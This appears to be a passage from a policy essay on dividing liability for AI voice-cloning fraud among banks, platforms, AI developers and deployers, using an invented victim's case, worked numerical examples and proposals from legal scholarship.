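Joint liability can backfire when one firm is bankrupt and the remaining firm is also short of money. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect. A small payment company that had to cover a bankrupt website's share might owe more than everything it owns. Since it can't lose more than it owns, taking further risks costs it nothing. In their model, joint liability gives better results than separate shares when the remaining firm is rich, and worse results when it could only just afford its own share. The rule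 therefore suits large banks and platforms better than start-ups.

Economists have a harsh remedy for wrongdoers who often escape liability. Schäfer and Schönenberger explain that if only half of victims recover anything, doubling the damages restores the incentive to take care. If investigators could trace only one cloned voice in five to the website that made it, damages would be multiplied by five, and the website in Ruth's case would owe £60,000. But a company bankrupted by one such judgment would pay nothing to the next victim, and a company abroad might ignore the judgment.

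### Dividing the AI companies' part

Fixed shares for model developers and deployers are hard to justify because the two know different things. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that developers know a model's weaknesses but not how people will use it, while deployers adapt it for the setting where harm occurs but are often smaller and less expert. Users know best what they intend to do, but that is of little help with fraud, where the user is the criminal.

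A developer's distance from the harm is also a reason for it to pay less. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that the work of a general-purpose model's developer is far removed from the eventual harm, and that the law usually limits liability to harm a company could foresee. The developer of the chatbot that wrote to Ruth could foresee that someone would misuse it, but little more. The developer of a voice model could foresee much more about what would result from a website with no consent check.

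A law could avoid deciding the split by making the deployer pay and letting it recover from the developer under their contract. Nguyen and colleagues favour leaving the split to contracts, because deployers and developers are usually companies that can negotiate. This would be simple for Ruth's banks, which would have to pursue only the website. It would fail if the website were a shell company with no assets, or if a powerful developer refused to accept any of the risk. Requiring deployers to carry insurance would deal with the first problem. The second is harder to fix, and is another reason to make a developer liable when it knowingly supplies a website that has no checks.

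Payment firms can't hear the impersonator's voice, but they are licensed, they hold records of every transfer, and a regulator can order them to pay. These are good reasons to make them pay first, even if they should not always bear the final cost.

### What scholars have proposed

Lui and Miglionico's proposal addresses AI scams most directly. They would divide liability among the creators of malicious deepfakes, the developers of the software and the social media platforms that carry the deepfakes. Developers and platforms would pay if they had negligently failed to manage risks or verify content, and a court would set the shares case by case. Developers and platforms would also need a licence before using the software.

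The proposal would charge companies that currently pay nothing, and it takes into account that scammers are usually too hard to find. But it would be slow, and it includes no method for setting each company's share. It also would not cover much of Ruth's case, because it applies to regulated platforms such as Facebook and Instagram but not to private messaging services such as WhatsApp. The paper argues that EU product liability law could already make developers liable for victims' losses, but that law does not compensate people who have lost only money.

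Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. To see how ordinary people assign blame, they asked 199 Americans to each act as a juror in two of four invented cases, one of them a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice. 36% of participants blamed the AI system itself in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't legally be at fault. In 73% of the answers that had blamed it, participants moved at least part of its share to the victim or the person using the AI, and not to the company that deployed it.

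Some of that shift occurs because removing one party and scaling up the rest raises everyone else's share. Even after allowing for this, 27% of the answers moved extra blame to the victim or the user. Under any rule that divides losses by fault, a victim's compensation falls as her share of the blame rises. The kidnapping case is a poor guide to Ruth's website, though, because the researchers wrote it so that the deployer had not contributed to the harm. Their proposal is also meant for unintentional harm, so it would need rewording to cover a careless company whose customer deliberately committed a crime.

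Other scholars have suggested ways to calculate the shares. Omri Ben-Shahar, whose work Lui and Miglionico discuss, would give each party a safety score based on its usual behaviour and charge safer parties less. This could work for a bank or platform with a long record, but not for an anonymous scammer or a new website. *Managing cascading disruptions through optimal liability assignment* (2024) offers a formula for chains in which one failure sets off the next. A firm pays most when the chain starts with its own failure. It pays a smaller fraction when an earlier firm's failure set off its own, on the reasoning that it might have failed anyway. If that fraction were 30% for the student's bank, and a platform's failure led to Ruth's payment, the bank would pay £3,600 and the platform £8,400. Somebody would still have to choose the 30% and decide where the failure began.

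Lui and Miglionico also describe a different approach from Geraint Howells and Christian Twigg-Flesner, who would let a consumer claim compensation without first working out which company was responsible. This separates compensating the victim from dividing the loss among firms, as does a refund followed by recourse.

### Refund first, recover afterwards

Under this combination, Ruth's bank would refund her within days, as it does now, and share the cost with the student's bank. The two banks could then recover their money from any company that had broken a defined duty. If the law required a live statement of consent from the speaker, the voice-cloning website would owe the banks up to £11,900, while the phone company would probably owe nothing. If nobody could identify the website, Ruth would still have her refund and the banks would bear the loss.

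Parliament would have to create this right. Lui and Miglionico cite a 2025 High Court case, Santander v CCP Graduate School, in which the court found that a bank had no duty to a fraud victim who was not its customer, even if it could foresee the harm. A voice-cloning website is even less directly involved in the payment than that bank was.

Under the combination, the payment firms in the invented example split refunds equally and can recover from a platform or voice service that omits its precaution. The receiving firm, the platform and the voice service all take precautions, for a net gain of £4m. The sending firm still takes none, because bearing half the loss is not enough to make its precaution worthwhile. If the receiving firm could also recover its half from a sending firm that had broken a duty, all four would take precautions and the gain would reach £4.2m. The UK rule's fixed split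 doesn't allow this.

These results assume that every breach comes to light. If recourse instead succeeded for only a fifth of the losses a firm could have prevented, the platform would still expect to pay £0.6m for omitting its £0.5m precaution, so it would take the precaution. The voice service would expect to pay only £0.1m, so it would not spend £0.4m on its own precaution. It would do so only if recourse succeeded for more than four-fifths of the losses. With these figures, recourse can give a platform reason to take precautions even if the evidence is often missing, but it has almost no effect on a voice service, whose part in a phone call is also harder to prove. For voice services, a regulator that tests consent checks and fines the services that fail may achieve more, because it doesn't need to trace any scams.

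An opinion article in Retail Banker International that supports making platforms pay also raises the difficulty of tracking where a fraud began. It quotes David Geale of the Payment Systems Regulator as accepting "in principle" that there should be incentives at the point of origin, if someone can identify it. The EU's rule on platforms avoids part of this problem because an earlier report of the same content can serve as evidence.

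Disputes over how to divide a loss could easily cost more than they recover. The average purchase scam involves too little money to justify paying a lawyer to examine a platform's records. Banks could combine a year's claims against one platform, investigate a random sample and apply the result to the rest. The law would have to permit this, and both sides would have to trust whoever drew the sample.

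A bank that can recover its losses from other firms has less reason to stop scams, so the law should reduce its claim if it broke its own duties. Small payment companies might also have to wait months to recover money they had already paid out.

The combination does not help people who have no right to a refund, such as those who sent their money abroad. They would have to bring their own claim against the website, with the delay and expense that refunds are meant to spare victims.

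### What would be fair?

An efficient division of the loss does not depend on who made money from the scam. Many people feel that a platform paid to show a fraudulent advert should contribute more than a phone company that carried one call, even if both could have prevented the same loss. That feeling is reasonable, but it mainly justifies making the platform give up what it earned. The voice-cloning website probably earned very little from Ruth's scammer, so charging it £11,900 needs a further reason, such as its failure to make a simple check.

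Consent matters too. Ruth agreed to send money, but she never agreed to the risk that a company would sell her daughter's voice to a stranger, and neither did Amy. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that software providers have sometimes made users responsible for managing risks, which can separate responsibility from control. A voice-cloning website takes this to an extreme when its main safeguard is a promise from the customer, who may be the criminal. Honest bank customers never agreed to pay for refunds either, though each pays only a little.

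The oldest of the three arguments is that a loss should fall on those able to absorb it. Nguyen and colleagues trace it to a 1944 opinion by Justice Roger Traynor in California, who reasoned that a manufacturer could insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public. Schäfer and Schönenberger point out that losing $1,000 hurts someone with $10,000 more than someone with $100,000. This is a strong reason to refund Ruth but a weak basis for dividing the loss among the firms afterwards, because a careful bank would have to pay for a careless start-up just because the bank is richer. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests considering both a company's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it. In Ruth's case, the website had the better chance of stopping the fraud at its source, but the banks have the money.

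Joint liability is also hard on companies that did little wrong. Suppose the banks have refunded £12,000 and sue a platform that was 75% at fault and a voice service that was 25% at fault. The banks have an independent 50% chance of winning against each. With separate shares, the platform would pay £4,500 on average and the voice service £1,500. Under joint liability, a company that loses alone owes the full £12,000. Calculated with Kornhauser and Revesz's method, the platform's average payment rises by a sixth, to £5,250, while the voice service's rises to £3,750, two and a half times what it would pay with separate shares.

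Kornhauser and Revesz argue that the fairness of the larger total depends on why the banks might lose their case. Joint liability brings the payments closer to the harm done if the companies were at fault and the banks merely struggle to prove it, but it overcharges the companies if it is doubtful whether they did anything wrong. A voice service that deleted its logs soon after the call would have little right to complain about having to pay on weak evidence, because those logs could have cleared it.
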